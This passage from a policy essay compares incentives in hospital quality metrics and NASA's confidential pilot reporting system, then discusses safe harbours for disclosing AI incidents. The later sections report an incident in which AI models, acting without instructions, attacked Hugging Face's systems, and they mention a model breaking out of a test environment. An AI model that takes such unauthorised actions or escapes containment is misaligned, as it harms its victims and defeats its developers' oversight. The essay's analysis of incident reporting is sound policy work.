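A rating that penalises careful searching may not lead anyone to search less. The most direct allegation that one has done so appears in CDC and CMS's *Adherence to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention’s (CDC’s) Infection Definitions*, which describes reports that some hospitals discouraged doctors from ordering tests for patients with symptoms of infection, because a positive result would have to go into the national figures. The agencies called the reports anecdotal and had no evidence of a widespread problem. Relias Media's *Do your duty* quotes an official who had no further information about the allegation.

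The same notice describes hospitals testing too much. Some reportedly tested patients without symptoms on arrival so that they could attribute a later infection to something the patient had brought in, because infections present on admission don't count against the hospital. If the reports are accurate, these hospitals changed their testing in whichever direction improved their figures.

The evidence on clots is somewhat better, though indirect. In 2008 Medicare stopped paying hospitals the extra cost of treating certain complications, including clots after hip and knee replacements. *Evaluation of Clinical and Economic Outcomes Following Implementation of a Medicare Pay-for-Performance* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2021) compared the affected operations with appendix and gallbladder operations that the policy didn't cover. If hospitals had responded by scanning much less, the rate of recorded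 clots should have fallen in the affected group relative to the other. Instead it rose by an estimated 0.02 percentage points relative to the other group, a difference well within chance.

This is evidence against a large response but not a moderate one. The margin of error includes a fall of 0.13 percentage points, or 1.3 clots per 1,000 patients, which would be substantial compared with the rates in the 2013 study. Kim and colleagues also didn't measure how often hospitals scanned for clots. An earlier Stanford study, reported by AJMC, found that clots after hip and knee replacements fell by 35 percent among Medicare patients once the payments stopped. Better prevention, fewer scans or different coding would each produce such a fall in recorded clots, though the study's lead author called it a "win-win".

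*Hospital-Acquired Condition Rate of Admitting Facility Does Not Predict Mortality* (Horn, O'Malley and colleagues, 2022) reviews other signs that hospitals reacted to the penalties. In a survey of 317 hospitals, most said they had changed their clinical practice because of Medicare's policy, for example by removing catheters earlier or taking routine cultures on admission. Another study found scores clustering around the penalty threshold, which might suggest manipulation, but the clustering disappeared when complications were classified differently. Hospitals also can't know the exact threshold in advance, because the penalty falls on whichever quarter of them scores worst.

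Doctors do react to public ratings in other ways. According to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 66 percent of heart surgeons in a New York survey said they would be less likely to perform a bypass on a high-risk patient than an equally risky operation whose results weren't published. Turning down a risky patient is different from choosing not to scan for clots, so the survey doesn't show that hospitals scan less. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to compare scanning rates before and after the penalties began, for similar patients inside and outside Medicare. On the evidence so far, the clot measure penalised careful hospitals, but nobody has shown that those hospitals scanned less as a result.

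### NASA's reports from pilots

Aviation has long had a reporting system that tries to protect the people who use it. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident. Their company warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the airline whose plane crashed.

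The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began receiving the reports instead, in what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports. NASA's analysts read them, sometimes call the reporter for details, and remove the names of people and airlines before adding a report to a public database. They also send the reporter a dated slip as proof of filing.

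Reporters get two kinds of protection. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the reports themselves to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as radar, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and it didn't reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
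- The person can prove that they sent the report within ten days.

Reports about accidents and crimes get neither protection. NASA passes these on, with names attached, to the authorities that investigate them.

The waiver is worth most to people who expect to be caught. If a pilot thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the FAA will discover an error and suspend them for 30 days, filing a report saves the pilot six days of suspension on average. If nobody else could have noticed the error, the waiver saves nothing. But NASA can learn about near misses that leave no trace only from reports. For these, the system relies mainly on confidentiality, which limits what pilots lose by reporting, and on pilots' concern for safety.

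By NASA's figures, reports have grown from about 400 a month in the programme's early days to over 8,000 a month more recently. But flying has also increased, pilots can now file online, and many airlines forward reports from their internal programmes. No study has compared similar pilots with and without immunity, so it is unclear how much of the growth immunity caused. The FAA's own programme would be the natural comparison, but it lasted less than a year.

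### Why the count can't be a safety score

A regulator can't use these reports to tell whether flying is getting safer. If reports of runway errors double, there may be twice as many errors, or pilots may have become more willing to admit them. NASA warns that the number of reports shows only that a problem happened at least that many times, not how common it is.

An airline that encourages its crews to report would look worst if airlines were ranked by number of reports, as the careful hospital does. NASA prevents this by removing the airline's name from the reports. The regulator therefore has to judge safety from evidence that doesn't depend on self-reporting, such as accident investigations and radar records.

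Information gathered for learning may therefore need a separate channel from information used for ranking. The Hospitalist's *Imperfect metrics are a potential problem* makes a similar distinction about the set of indicators that includes the clot rate. These indicators can help a hospital find its own weaknesses, but they have real limitations when officials use them for public reporting, payments and rankings.

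Medicare partly separates penalties for not reporting from penalties for poor results. Its quality reporting programme cuts a hospital's annual payment increase by a quarter if the hospital fails to submit data, but not if the results are poor. In the notation of the first section, the programme raises U without adding to L. CMS (2026) is adding a measure of clots after surgery to this programme, which will draw on electronic medical records and first affect payments for fiscal 2030. The separation is incomplete because Medicare publishes many of the results and could later move the measure into the penalty programme.

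A rater that still needs a ranking can base it on something the rated party has little power to overlook. Horn and colleagues chose deaths for this reason. They compared matched groups of injured patients, about 791,000 each, at trauma centres with few and with many recorded complications. Mortality was 1.22 percent at the centres with few recorded complications and 1.02 percent at those with many. Some of that gap may come from differences between patients that the matching missed, but a penalty based on complications would have fallen on the wrong centres. Deaths are a poor substitute for rarer harms, though, and AI raters can't wait for people to die before they assign grades. They would do better to have an assessor run the same search on every product, so that a maker's own diligence can't lower its grade.

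### Safe harbours for AI

Several recent proposals would bring something like aviation's immunity to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts on safety, cybersecurity and governance. Participants worried about what happens to a developer or evaluator that discloses a danger before a fix exists. Without legal protection, developers and evaluators may have strong reasons to suppress the information. The paper recommends safe harbours for good-faith reports. It also recommends tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the general findings and trusted technical bodies get the details.

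Workshop participants also wanted a neutral body, outside both government and industry, to receive reports, and cited NASA's system as a model. But NASA is part of the government, and pilots trust it because it can't punish them. A body outside government that had to hand its files to a regulator would be less useful to a nervous developer. NASA's system also mostly protects individuals, whereas the AI proposals mostly concern companies, which have lawyers, competitors and more to hide.

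*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face to argue that while reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't cooperate. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report more kinds of incident, including some that have caused no harm, and let them anonymise and combine the reports. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments. If a duty to report applies only to what an assessment finds, companies can avoid reporting by assessing less, so they have the same incentive that the clot rate gives hospitals.

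Anonymity would protect an AI developer less than it protects a pilot. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so a report that one model broke out of a test environment would be easy to trace. Combining reports hides the source better but removes the details that make them useful. Arnold and Llerena want to know how quickly a company detected an incident and whether it had seen warning signs before. A plaintiff would need the same facts to prove negligence, so a company is unlikely to volunteer them without protection.

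### When immunity protects the careless

That overlap is also the best argument against a safe harbour. A company could take a reckless risk, report it promptly and escape the consequences. Something close to this happened at Southwest Airlines in 2007. Besides its system for individuals, the FAA lets airlines disclose their own violations and avoid a fine if they act quickly and correct the problem. Southwest used this programme to disclose that it had missed required inspections for cracks in dozens of aircraft. It kept flying the planes for days afterwards, and an FAA supervisor let it. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty only in 2008, after whistleblowers within the agency spoke up.

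The failure was in enforcement, not in the written conditions. An airline must report a violation before the FAA finds out by other means, the violation must be inadvertent, and the airline must stop it immediately and carry out a lasting fix. Southwest had not stopped its violation. The conditions work only if someone checks that they are met, and an official who depends on a company's goodwill for information may be reluctant to check.

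The details would decide whether OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face met the same conditions. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Whether OpenAI reported before others found out depends on whether that means finding out about the attack or about who was behind it, and on when OpenAI itself knew. The models acted without instructions, so the break-in may have been inadvertent. But California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, and a broad safe harbour could have blocked that claim before a court examined it.

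A narrower safe harbour would keep the report out of evidence, as the FAA's regulation does, but let the state prove its case from other sources. It could also waive only government fines, so that Hugging Face and other victims could still sue. Both limits would make the protection less attractive, so some companies would stay silent. Pilots accept similar limits, but they know radar may already have recorded the mistake. A safe harbour for AI will probably attract few reports until developers face a similar chance that someone else will find the problem first.
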